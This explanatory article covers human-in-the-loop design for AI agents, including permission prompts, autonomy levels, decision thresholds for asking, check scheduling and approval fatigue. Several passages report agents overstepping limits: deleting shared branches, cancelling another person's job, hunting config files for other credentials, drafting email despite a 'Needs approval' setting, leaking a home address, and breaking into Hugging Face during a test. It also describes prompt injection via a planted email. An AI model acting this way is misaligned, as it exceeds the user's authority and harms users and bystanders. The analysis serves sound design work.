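# Human-in-the-loop design for AI agents: consent in advance, learned preferences and fewer interruptions

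## Where a human decision can enter an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools that read or change things outside the conversation. A tool call is a single operation that the agent requests, such as sending an email, running a command or making a payment. Human-in-the-loop design sets which decisions a person must make before the agent may continue, when the person makes them, and what happens to the other decisions.

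An agent works with somebody else's authority. A chatbot's error usually stays on the screen as text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in live software the same error can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer. Asking the user before every action would catch some of these errors, but it would also use up much of the time saved by delegating, and people who see many harmless requests start to approve them unread. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in the first half of 2026. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could not inspect or control very well.

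### One task from request to result

A user might give an assistant access to her email, calendar and a payment card, then write, "Book my trip to the Lisbon conference for under €900, move the meetings that clash and clear out my inbox."

The model cannot do any of this by itself. It produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a flight search with two airports and two dates. Software around the model runs the call and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next call. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until the task is done or the agent needs to check in with a person.

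For the Lisbon trip, the agent reads the calendar, searches for flights and hotels, compares the totals with €900, and pays for one of each. It then finds the meetings that fall on the travel days, checks when the other participants are free, and moves the meetings. The calendar service then notifies everyone. Finally, the agent opens the inbox messages, archives or deletes them, and writes a short summary of what it did.

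At every step, the model requests an action and the surrounding software executes it. A human decision can come between the request and its execution. For example, the software can hold a payment until the user answers, regardless of what the model has written. Instructing the model to "ask before paying" is weaker because it works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

### Before, during and after the work

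With front-loaded consent, the user makes many of her decisions before the agent starts, so fewer remain for later. The agent can ask her clarifying questions (does "clear out" mean archive or delete?) or show her a plan to correct. She may also have set standing rules (allow, ask or never) that the system applies to every action of a given kind. Anthropic explains that a user of Claude's apps can let the agent read her calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before anything happens.

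While the agent works, the user usually controls it through permission prompts, which are requests to approve or deny a single action, such as paying €412 for a particular flight. The user can also watch the agent's progress and stop it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, although they also turned on full automatic approval more often. Anthropic's interpretation is that people shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

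After the work, the user can review the result and undo parts of it. This spares her the waiting, but it works only if she notices the error and can still reverse it. Programmers can undo an agent's edits because version control keeps earlier copies of their files. For this reason, Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer, lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check. But the user can't take back a message cancelling Thursday's meeting once the client has read it.

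### Asking about everything, or about nothing

Suppose the trip takes four searches and two payments. The agent reads the calendar once and finds four clashing meetings, each of which needs a look-up and a change. The inbox holds 200 messages, and the agent opens each one and then files or deletes it. That makes 6 calls for travel, 9 for the calendar and 400 for the inbox, 415 in all. If the software exempts every call that only reads from approval, 206 prompts remain. At ten seconds each, answering them takes over half an hour, during which the user has to stay at her desk.

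If the mail tool accepts fifty messages per call, the 206 prompts shrink to 10. But one click then covers fifty messages, and few people will read fifty subject lines before they click. The number of prompts depends on how the software divides the work, and is a poor measure of how many decisions deserve the user's attention. Here there may be half a dozen, perhaps including the two payments, a meeting with an important client, and the meaning of "clear out".

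In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the calls and could not see any review that customers carried out downstream.

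Removing the prompts altogether exposes users to errors that agents have already made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several from an internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a body of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. "Clear out my inbox" is ambiguous in the same way. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job on the computing cluster with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. An assistant looking for "the budget meeting" can make the same mistake. A third agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Such errors also occur outside software companies.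 Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report of September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house.

### Four causes of unwanted actions

Overreach is any action the agent takes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may not address another. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

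- **Overeagerness.** The agent has understood the goal and tries to help, but takes more initiative than the user would approve. It finds a company card number in an old email, say, and uses it when her own card fails.
- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by taking a calendar that the whole team shares for a private one.
- **Planted instructions**, which security researchers call prompt injection. Somebody hides an order in a web page, file or email, such as a command to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. An agent that is clearing out an inbox has to open that email.
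- **A goal of its own.** The model pursues something that neither the user nor anybody else has set it to do, which researchers call misalignment.

Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this last cause in practice at the time. Michael and Roesner include a later incident among the dangers they cite. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Such a break-in could come from a goal of the agents' own or from extreme overeagerness, and there is no sharp boundary between the two.

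A better understanding of the user helps most against overeagerness. An agent that knows whether she would accept a 6 a.m. departure, or let an assistant move a meeting with her manager, can stay within her limits. This understanding also helps against honest mistakes when the agent has misread what she meant, but not when it is wrong about the world, because her habits don't reveal facts such as who else uses the calendar.

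Knowing the user helps an agent only indirectly against planted instructions. Forwarding ten messages to a stranger may look odd beside the user's earlier requests, but an attacker can choose an action that looks ordinary. This knowledge offers no protection against a model with a goal of its own, and might even make the user easier to persuade. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists as an open problem how to detect and prevent agents that gradually lead an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Anthropic notes that blocking the action works in all four cases, whatever produced it. Hard limits on an agent's actions are therefore still needed, however well it comes to know its user.

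### Levels of automation

Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their work is the origin of a ten-level scale, from fully manual control to automation that leaves the human out, which ranks systems chiefly by who has the final say. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea through later human factors research to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

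For AI agents there is no single agreed yardstick. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes schemes that grade autonomy by how well the agent performs, by the agent's role and by the user's role. Feng and colleagues chose the user's role, and define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. For the Lisbon trip, their five levels would look roughly like this:

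| Level | User's role | What happens on the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and searches; the agent suggests queries, summarises hotel pages and acts only on her command |
| 2 | Collaborator | She and the agent edit one plan and share out the work; she can take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks for her preferences and advice along the way |
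| 4 | Approver | The agent comes to her only when it cannot proceed, lacks a password or needs her to sign off a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; she can read a log and press an emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its ability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations unattended in the background has high autonomy.

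A single level per agent is too coarse for the trip. The same user may want level 5 for reading her calendar, level 3 for choosing a hotel and level 4 for the payment, all within a few minutes. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning a level is also a problem, because it measures only how much help the agent needs. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds approvals, then advice and so on, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An agent that could arrange the whole trip unaided would be rated level 5, but it would still have no right to spend more than the user allowed.

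### Information, preference and authority

An agent may ask its user for information, a preference or authority. Information is a fact the agent lacks, such as the hours of the conference or the user's home airport. It has a correct answer, which the agent can often find elsewhere. A preference ranks options that are all acceptable, such as a direct flight and a cheaper one with a change in Madrid. Only the user can settle it, although the agent may be able to make a good guess from her earlier choices.

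Authority is the right to act on the user's behalf. Her request authorises a flight and a hotel for under €900. If the only decent combination costs €940, the agent still needs her consent, even if it correctly predicts that she would agree. She can give that consent in advance, through a standing rule that lets the agent go slightly over budget, or when the agent asks.

According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode uses the user's own words to determine what she has authorised, and treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until she says otherwise. For example, it does not treat "Can we fix this?" as permission to fix anything. Michael and Roesner found the Claude chatbot less strict. With the relevant permission set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking them, and when they asked why, it claimed to have inferred permission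 from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but an agent that inferred permission for a payment in the same way would be treating a guess about the user's wishes as her consent.

A single pause can involve more than one of the three. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files the receipts from a business trip until the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent is missing information because it does not know the limit. It also requests authority to look when it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

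Some figures exist on how often each need arises. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons why Claude Code stopped of its own accord in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which is mostly a matter of preference, in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, and to request approval before an action in 11%. Two other categories are harder to classify. Vague or incomplete requests (13%) can involve any of the needs, and missing credentials or access (12%) involve both information and authority, since a password is information that also grants access. These figures come from one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, where the agent can undo much of what it does. An assistant that handles travel and email may need to ask for authority much more often.

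## When a question is worth the interruption

If only half a dozen of the Lisbon trip's decisions deserve the user's attention, the agent or the software around it needs a way to pick them out. Decision theory offers one method, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this method to whether a software assistant should act, ask or leave the user alone.

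### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, tried the idea in LookOut, an assistant for the Outlook email and calendar program. Whenever the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely she was to want to make an appointment or see her calendar. Horvitz had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was high.

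The model behind this needs one probability and a handful of values. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. For each option, the designer puts a value between 0 and 1 on the outcome if she wants the action and another on the outcome if she doesn't. The expected utility of acting is then

p × (value of acting when she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when she doesn't)

and the same sum with other values gives the expected utility of doing nothing. As p rises, acting becomes more attractive compared with doing nothing, and at some threshold, which Horvitz calls p*, the two are equal. Solving for it gives

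p* = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where the harm is what an unwanted action loses compared with doing nothing, and the benefit is what a wanted action gains. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the agent should be at least 90% sure before it acts.

Asking is a third option. It usually beats acting when the user does not want the action, and falls a little short of acting when she does, because she has to answer first. Suppose the agent cannot tell whether she wants Thursday's client meeting moved or would rather join it by phone from Lisbon. With some illustrative values, the choice looks like this:

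| Option | She wants it moved | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Move the meeting | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Leave it alone | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the agent cannot ask, it should move the meeting when it is more than 67% sure. If it can ask, it should leave the meeting alone below 33%, ask between 33% and 89%, and move it without asking above 89%.

These thresholds shift with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more damage when the user is deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting, while a user in a hurry loses more if the assistant does nothing, which lowers it. A question can also be too disruptive to be worth asking. If the user is giving a talk and both values for asking fall by 0.2, the range in which the agent should ask shrinks to a single point, 67%, where asking gains nothing.

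LookOut could also do just part of a task. When it could not work out a day and time from a message, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user do the rest. An agent that drafts the message to the client but does not send it makes the same compromise. This is often better than a guess or a question, because the user can see what the agent was going to do and correct it.

The thresholds are only as accurate as the values used to calculate them. LookOut's mistakes did little harm (an unwanted window on the screen), so rough values were good enough. A travel agent's mistakes range from a slightly worse seat to a lost client, and it is hard to put both on one scale from 0 to 1 without making the small ones negligible. Horvitz let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, which is reasonable for one calendar assistant but would be tedious for an agent with dozens of tools.

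### When the user may not notice the error

Horvitz's values for asking also leave it to the designer to allow for a user who answers without thinking. A rule of thumb brings this possibility into the open. It is a simplification, not a published result, and it assumes that the agent will go ahead unless the user stops it. It needs four quantities:

- **q**, the probability that the intended action is wrong;
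- **L**, the loss if a wrong action goes ahead;
- **c**, the cost of interrupting the user;
- **r**, the probability that the user, when asked about a wrong action, notices the error and stops it.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is q × L. If it does, the user pays c every time, and the errors she misses still cost q × (1 − r) × L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

q × r × L > c

Suppose an interruption takes one minute and a wrong hotel booking takes 50 minutes to sort out, so c = 1 and L = 50. If the user always notices a wrong booking, asking is worth the interruption when the probability of error exceeds 2% (1 ÷ 50). If the user notices only 13.6% of wrong bookings (r = 0.136, a rate explained in the next section), the threshold rises to about 15% (1 ÷ (0.136 × 50)).

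So a careless approver makes the question less valuable, but she doesn't make the action safer. Take a booking with a 10% chance of being wrong and an expected loss of five minutes. Asking the careless user would save about 0.7 of those minutes but take one minute, so by the formula the agent should not ask, even though the risk remains. It is usually better to change something else. The agent could choose a hotel with free cancellation, which lowers L, or show the dates and price so that an error is easier to see, which raises r.

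The value of r may also depend on how often the agent asks. Suppose four decisions each have a 10% chance of being wrong and 200 routine ones each have a 0.5% chance, all with L = 50. If the agent asks only about the four and the user catches 90% of errors, each question saves 4.5 minutes and takes one, for a net gain of 14 minutes. If the agent asks about all 204 and the user, worn down, catches only 20%, the 200 routine questions waste 190 minutes. The other four no longer gain anything, because each saves one minute and takes one. The fall from 90% to 20% is invented, but any real fall would also make each question less useful, and a designer who assesses each prompt separately will miss this.

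The formula leaves out several things. A user may refuse a correct action, which also does harm. Her answer may help the agent with later decisions, so a question early in a long collaboration can be worth more than its immediate benefit. The agent may have to estimate q itself, and if it has misread the request, its estimate is likely to be confident and wrong. Part of L may also fall on someone who wasn't consulted, such as the client who receives the cancellation.

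The formula's most serious omission is whether the user has authorised the action. However small q is, the agent still needs the user's consent for the €940 trip. The formula is suited to choosing among actions the user has already authorised, or to deciding how carefully to check them.

### Where to put the checks in a long task

Both rules so far deal with one action at a time. In a task with many steps, an early error can spoil everything that follows, and a late check takes longer because there is more to review. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where to place the checks in such a task.

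They began by watching eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. After a first task in which they checked every step, the participants checked only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked doing so. Most handled errors in the same way, which Zhou and colleagues call the confirmation–diagnosis–correction–redo cycle:

1. **Confirmation.** The user compares the result with what she wanted.
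2. **Diagnosis.** If something is wrong, she goes back and inspects the steps in order until she finds the first bad one.
3. **Correction.** She tells the agent what to do differently.
4. **Redo.** She waits while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one case the list showed a click on 4 July while the screenshot showed 9 July. A user who reads only the list would approve that booking. In five of the 40 trials, participants failed to identify an error, although their task was to find errors. Some of these cases were matters of taste, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links.

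The scheduling model turns the cycle into expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from i to the end of the task is the sum of two parts:

- the time to confirm step j, plus, if all is well, the expected time from j to the end;
- for each step m at which the first error could have occurred, the probability of that error multiplied by the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m, correct the error, redo steps m to j and then finish the task from m − 1.

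The probability that the first error occurs at step m is the probability that all the steps between i and m succeed and m fails. In the model, an error persists until the user finds it, so the agent never recovers by itself. The user in the model also recognises every wrong state she checks, so r is 1 in the notation of the rule of thumb.

Trying every possible schedule would soon become impractical, so Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its smallest parts first and storing the answers. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. For each starting point, it compares every possible place for the next check and keeps the best one. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the software reruns the calculation on the remaining steps.

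Their small example has five steps with success probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every confirmation, inspection and repeated step takes one unit of time. The best schedule is to check after step 2 and at the end. Solving their equation by hand gives an expected total of about 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for a check after every step and 9.7 for a single check at the end. These totals exclude the agent's first run and the corrections, which do not affect the choice of schedule. The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and it catches their errors before three more steps build on them.

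### What the experiment with 48 people found

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. The agents were simulated, which kept their speed and errors the same for everyone. Participants supervised them in three kinds of task: filling a shopping cart in 8 steps, editing an image in 12, and playing the cooking game *Overcooked* in 16. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end.

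Tasks took 229 seconds on average with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with the check at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, seven preferred the check at the end and two had no preference. People spent more time confirming in total, but they saved more than that on diagnosing problems and redoing work. Each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

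Nearly all of the gain came from early errors. The extra checks cut total time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The headline figure covers only tasks that contained an error. Each participant also did just one error-free task, so that they would not come to expect a mistake every time. Extra checks can only add time to a run without errors, so the average saving in ordinary use would depend heavily on how often the agent fails.

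The setting also made the user's job easier than usual. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants knew they were there to find errors and had no other work to return to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that well-spaced checks save time when people are paying attention, but it cannot show whether the same people would still read the checks properly after a month.

Some participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although the agent often failed at it. The scheduler used the measured error rates, so it called for more checks than these participants thought necessary. Its schedule makes the best use of time, but a user who considers a check pointless may not look closely.

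### How the schedule changes with stronger agents

In their experiment, Zhou and colleagues set the success rate per step between 87.5% and 93%. They justify this range with benchmarks on which models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 completed roughly 30% of multi-step tasks. At a 90% success rate per step, about 35% of ten-step tasks would succeed. Current models make fewer errors on tasks of this length.

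The paper shows how the need for checks changes as agents improve. In a 16-step image-editing task, an agent with a success rate of 70% or less needs a check at nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks falls quickly, and at 99% only the final check remains. For short tasks, then, there is little reason to add intermediate checks for a stronger agent, at least if the aim is to save time.

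But people also give stronger agents longer tasks. An agent that succeeds at 99.5% of steps will complete a 200-step task without error only about 37% of the time, which is hardly better than the agents in the experiment. A rough approximation, which is not in the paper but follows from its cost terms when errors are rare, puts the best number of steps between checks at

√(2 × confirmation time ÷ (error rate × (inspection time + redo time)))

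With the paper's timings for image editing (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one), this gives a check about every 4 steps at 91% success, every 12 at 99% and every 17 or 18 at 99.5%. Even at 99.5%, the 200-step task would need about 11 checks. Because of the square root, an agent's error rate has to fall a hundredfold before the checks can be ten times further apart.

The number of checks matters more than their exact placement, at least when all steps are about equally reliable. Zhou and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs for each of many schedules that placed checks at random. The best of these came close to the optimised schedule, while schedules with far too many or far too few checks did much worse. A developer who can only estimate the error rates could therefore still get most of the benefit. Placement matters more when some steps are much less reliable than others.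 In another simulation, which had a group of four unreliable steps, the scheduler concentrated its checks there.

The model assumes that errors last until the user finds them, so it would schedule too many checks for a stronger agent that tests its own work and repairs its mistakes. It also assumes a clear difference between right and wrong results. This holds for a shopping list but not for a choice between two decent hotels, which depends on the user's preference rather than an error rate.

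The model's largest gap is that it counts only time. At 99% success per step, a 16-step task still has a 15% chance of containing an error, and the recommended single check at the end would reveal it only after the agent had sent the email or made the payment. Redoing the task can't undo a message that the client has already read. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. They leave financial loss, embarrassment and risk to future work.

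### The rules that developers write for their models

An agent rarely has trustworthy numbers for q, L and r, so developers describe in words when a model should ask and try to train it to follow that description. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reasoning that models that take consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

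In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI (2025), similar to the inbox problem, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. This filter is useful because a question isn't worth an interruption if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. The assistant can sort the files into folders without asking, since almost any reading of the request allows that, but it should ask before deleting them because only one reading does.

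An agent can often show the user an assumption instead of asking a question. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the new version in which the model helps somebody compare job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them. The user can then glance at the assumptions instead of answering a question. This works well for advice, where nothing happens until the user decides, but much less well for a payment.

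OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several considerations for side effects, the changes an agent causes in the outside world: avoiding irreversible actions where possible, keeping actions in proportion to the goal, reducing bad surprises and favouring approaches that can be undone. The model has to balance these against finishing the task quickly and well. Most of them reduce L in the rule of thumb, so the agent needs to ask fewer questions.

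The October 2026 version changes how binding this guidance is. According to Infobae, controlling and communicating side effects is now a "user-level" principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. OpenAI's earlier version defined a user-level principle as a default that users and developers can override, but only explicitly. A user can tell the agent to delete files without worrying about backups, but the agent may not infer this permission from her impatient tone. A company that builds a product on the model can also loosen the default for its customers, who may never see that instruction.

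OpenAI is stricter about the scope of the agent's autonomy. In an example reported by Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model must propose a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour time limit before it books a business trip to London. It may not exceed these limits afterwards, even if doing so would serve the user's interests. Expected utility plays no part in this rule, so however sure the agent is that a $4,100 trip would please the user, it has to ask first, as with the €940 trip to Lisbon.

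Other examples in Clubic's account show when a question is unnecessary. A user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. When he later wants a chocolate fondant, the model asks once and places the order if he confirms. When he orders cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask, because his request was clearly not meant to cover them. A user can also authorise the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, although it must still stop in certain circumstances involving the bank details.

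These examples are easier than many real decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The criticism seems fair for at least one example that Clubic describes, because hardly anyone would dispute the answer. In it, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the model must not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exemption. An inbox with 200 messages, some of which the user may want to keep, is a harder case because both the chance of error and the possible loss are moderate. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the spec.

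Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution, a written set of principles for its Claude models. The January 2026 version acknowledges that waiting for a human during a long task can take a lot of time. It encourages Claude to look for ways to avoid this delay, such as finding a way to ask someone a question while it continues working, or making its choices clear and reversible. It also says that Claude should take special care with destructive actions, and that a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

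This leaves more to Claude's judgment during the task than OpenAI's London example, which fixes the limits before the work starts. It also allows the burden of asking to vary. On the Lisbon trip, an agent could ask about the client meeting and search for hotels while it waits, so the question would hold up only one part of the work. The user would still have to read the question properly to give a useful answer.

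## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

A question protects the user only if she reads it, so the rule of thumb includes r, her chance of catching an error. Researchers found the same problem with computer security warnings long before agents existed, and their experiments show how r falls as a dialog becomes familiar.

### Habituation, tiredness and trust

By the 150th prompt of the Lisbon trip, the user may click "approve" because she no longer takes in the text, because she is tired, or because she has concluded that the agent's requests are safe. An observer would see the same quick click in each case.

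Habituation is the decline in attention to a signal that is repeated without consequence. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a basic form of learning, found in everything from single-celled organisms to people, that filters out whatever has not mattered before. When someone first sees a warning, their brain forms a model of it. If later warnings look similar, the brain relies on the model and examines the screen less closely, so the person can miss a dangerous request in a familiar box. People aren't aware of this process, so they can't reliably report it, and reminding them to pay attention probably does little to prevent it.

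A habit is a learned action that follows a cue, such as pressing Enter whenever a box appears. It is distinct from habituation, but a user who sees hundreds of prompts can develop both, so that she stops looking at the box and responds without thinking.

Tiredness reduces attention to everything, including things the user has never seen, and it passes with rest. Habituation reduces attention to the repeated signal and others that resemble it, so changing how a prompt looks can restore some attention. Trust can be reasonable, because if 149 requests were harmless, the next one probably is too, and the effort of reading it may outweigh the benefit. A user who stops reading for this reason is choosing to do so, and would presumably read more carefully after a bad surprise.

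Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without judging them after seeing many harmless ones. It can come from tiredness, habituation, a decision to trust the agent, or any mixture of these. The mixture matters to a designer because a break helps a tired user and changing the prompt's appearance helps a habituated one, but neither gives a user who has decided to trust the agent a reason to start reading.

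### Five days in a scanner, three weeks on a phone

To separate habituation from tiredness, Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half changed between four versions, which had a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggling movement or a zoom. Twenty of the software pictures were new each day. Tiredness should weaken the response to both new and old pictures, so the researchers used the new ones as a baseline.

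Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of times people's eyes came to rest during a viewing also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but on the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. Attention fell less for warnings that changed their appearance than for fixed ones.

Participants in the first experiment lay in a scanner and looked at 260 images a day, which is unlike ordinary computer use, and they never had to decide whether to obey a warning. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed apps on their own Android phones over 15 weekdays. Each day the students chose three apps from an app store that the researchers had built but pretended not to control. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students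 had to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They passed a quiz on these four permissions before they started.

At first, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning refused 55%, while those whose warning kept changing appearance refused 76%. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, about as many as an agent might show in a few minutes.

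In the paper's statistical model, each additional exposure to the fixed warning lowered the odds of a safe decision by about 2.7%, which halves the odds after roughly 26 warnings. For the changing warning, the odds halved after about 58. These rates come from one app store and one group of students, so we can't use them to predict what happens on an agent's 200th prompt, but they suggest that a few dozen repetitions are enough to make safe decisions noticeably less likely.

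Trust could explain part of the fall, because no risky app harmed any student. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was true of both groups. That answers the objection for the 21-point gap between the groups, but not for the 11-point fall in the group with the changing warning, which could be due to trust, boredom with a three-week chore or habituation that the new designs failed to prevent. The students still worried about the permissions themselves at the end, rating their concern about the four forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2 for the harmless ones.

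### Browser warnings that most people obeyed

Many security researchers used to think that warnings were useless. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) tested that belief on 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed to people who had agreed to share usage data. The warnings covered sites that spread malicious software, phishing sites (imitations that steal passwords), and SSL errors, which occur when the browser can't verify that it has a secure connection to the right site. Users could respond to each warning by leaving or by clicking through to the site.

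| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings. One likely reason is that the malware and phishing warnings came from a list of dangerous sites that was almost always right. SSL errors often result from a badly configured but harmless server, so users had more reason to think an SSL warning was a false alarm.

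Chrome's SSL warnings also show signs of fatigue, with people clicking through the most common type more often and faster than a rarer one. The most common type made up 56% of warnings and had a click-through rate of 82%, with a median time of about 1.7 seconds for decisions to proceed. Warnings about expired certificates made up 18%, and had a rate of 57% and a median of 2.7 seconds. This is a correlation, and the common errors may differ from the rare ones in other ways. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit, which may be one reason for the large gap between the two browsers.

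Technically skilled people were not clearly less likely to click through warnings. On Linux, which attracts technically experienced users, people clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, but the Firefox result is still a reason to doubt that programmers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

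An agent's permission prompts are much more like the SSL warnings than the malware warnings, because they are frequent, they look alike and nearly all of them concern something harmless.

### The steps between a prompt and a good decision

Inattention is only one way for a prompt to fail. Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, provides a checklist of what has to go right between a security message and the behaviour it should produce. She adapted it from research on warnings, and intends it for finding weak points before a system is built as well as for explaining failures afterwards. Applied to the Lisbon trip, the steps that concern how the user processes the message look like this:

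| Step | What the user must do | A failure on the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Attention switch | Notice the message | She is writing a report and closes the box to get back to it |
| Attention maintenance | Stay with it long enough to take it in | She recognises the box and approves before reaching the hotel dates |
| Comprehension | Understand it | She doesn't realise that "update event" will also notify the client |
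| Knowledge acquisition | Know what to do about it | She sees the wrong date but can't tell whether "deny" cancels one booking or the whole trip |
| Retention and transfer | Remember earlier advice and see that it applies | She knows not to give callers her password, but gives it to an agent that asks |

Habituation belongs to the first two steps. A prompt that holds the user's full attention can still fail at a later step, where better wording or security training would help. Cranor adds that people may lack the motivation or the ability to respond well, and that experts may wrongly reason that they can ignore a warning. An attacker or a technical fault can also corrupt the message before it reaches the user. The mismatch that Zhou and colleagues found between the date an agent listed and the one it clicked is a fault of this kind.

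Cranor first advises leaving the human out wherever software is likely to make the better decision. She also warns against frequent interruptions about minor hazards, because people may learn to ignore similar warnings about serious ones. Many agents create this situation, since a prompt to archive a newsletter and a prompt to pay €412 may appear in the same box with the same two buttons.

### What a 97% approval rate means

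Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents. Anthropic suggests that many people approve individual commands by reflex, since they do push back on other kinds of request.

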